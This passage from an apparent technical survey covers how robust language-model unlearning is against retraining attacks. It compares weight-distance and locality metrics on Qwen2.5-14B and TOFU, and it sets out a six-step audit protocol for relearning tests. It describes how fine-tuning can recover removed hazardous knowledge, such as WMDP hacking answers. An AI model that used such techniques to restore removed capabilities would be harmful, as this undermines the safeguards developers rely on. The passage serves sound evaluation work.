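A simpler idea is to move the weights further from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) linked resistance to relearning with the distance between the original and unlearned weights, $\lVert\theta_u - \theta_0\rVert$. Chen and colleagues object that distance doesn't show which weights moved. They added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, moving its weights a distance of 404. The model still answered 56.2% of the WMDP hacking questions correctly, down from 58.3%, and further training on retained text lowered its accuracy by another 2.7 points. The distance and the lack of recovery made the model look robust even though it had forgotten almost nothing.

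They propose measuring where the change falls. For each weight, they calculate an importance for the forget text, $F$, and for the retain text, $R$, based on the weight's size and how strongly each text activates its input. If $D$ is the squared change in each weight, the score is

$$\cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D).$$

A high score means that unlearning changed weights used mainly for the forgotten material. Across 30 unlearned TOFU models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount of recovery, compared with −0.36 for distance. Without the models made with the paper's own method, the correlations were −0.74 and −0.10. The score is still a coarse guide, because it is close to zero for all the standard methods.

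Their own method sets 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero, choosing those that matter most for the forget text. After training on both sets of TOFU authors, the model had an extraction strength of 0.104, compared with 0.742 for RMU. On Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on hacking questions fell to 42.9% and didn't recover, but the MMLU score also dropped, from 78.8% to 66.8%. The attack made only one pass over the data at one learning rate, and on Qwen it used only retained text, so a more determined attacker might do much better.

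**LOCUS** was tested with 100 steps of retraining at a single learning rate. The model regained about a quarter of its lost accuracy after 25 steps and about three-quarters after 100, when the score was still rising. Stopping at 25 steps would have made the removal look much more durable.

In *Spectral Unlearning*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) change the training procedure instead of the loss. They update each weight matrix as a whole rather than adjusting each weight separately, and report that this also reduces recovery after relearning. Their method can be combined with NPO or RMU, so developers could test it alongside the other defences.

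### A protocol for the retraining test

An auditor can combine the strongest parts of these experiments.

1. **Check the facts for independence.** Remove duplicates, questions about the same fact and questions that test a skill. Then retrain a model that never learned the facts on T. Its accuracy on V should stay near chance. For facts from pretraining there may be no such model, which makes the check for duplicates more important.
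2. **Rotate the parts.** Use each of the five parts as V in turn. With 157 facts in each part, this gives 785 test answers and a margin of error of at most about 3.5 percentage points. Two rotations give about 5.5.
3. **Run the controls.** Give the original model and, where possible, the never-trained model exactly the same retraining. Add a model that is known to hide its knowledge, like the one with frozen layers. If the attack can't recover the facts from that model, it is too weak to test anything else.
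4. **Search for the best learning rate.** Try the same range on every model, and extend it if the best result is at either end. Deeb and Roger tried six rates and kept the best of six passes over the data, making 36 results. Picking the highest of 36 can raise the score of a model with no knowledge by up to about five points through luck. The auditor should choose the settings on one part of V and report accuracy on another.
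5. **Vary the budget.** Start with a few facts from T and go up to all of them, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Run separate tests with retained text, with unrelated text and with 4-bit storage. Budgets should reflect what a realistic attacker could afford, which for an open-weight model is usually far more than 100 steps.
6. **Fix the stopping rule in advance.** Continue until accuracy on V has stopped rising over several checks or the budget runs out. If it is still rising at the end, the result is only a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

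The report should give accuracy on V before unlearning, after unlearning and throughout retraining, with the same curves for the controls. It should also include scores for the model's general abilities, since a broken model may fail to recover anything. The rise in accuracy isn't enough, because it will also be small if the model forgot little. The auditor can summarize the results with the ratio used for J-Access, replacing the share of accessible names with accuracy on V after the same retraining. For example, if the unlearned model scores 55%, the never-trained model 28% and the original 64%, the result is (55 − 28) / (64 − 28), so the unlearned model has kept 75% of the knowledge that the test can detect. Without a never-trained model, the auditor can use the chance score instead, but should say so. A result near zero means this attack, with this budget, recovered almost nothing. The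 auditor should therefore publish every setting, including the ones that failed, so that others can try a stronger attack.
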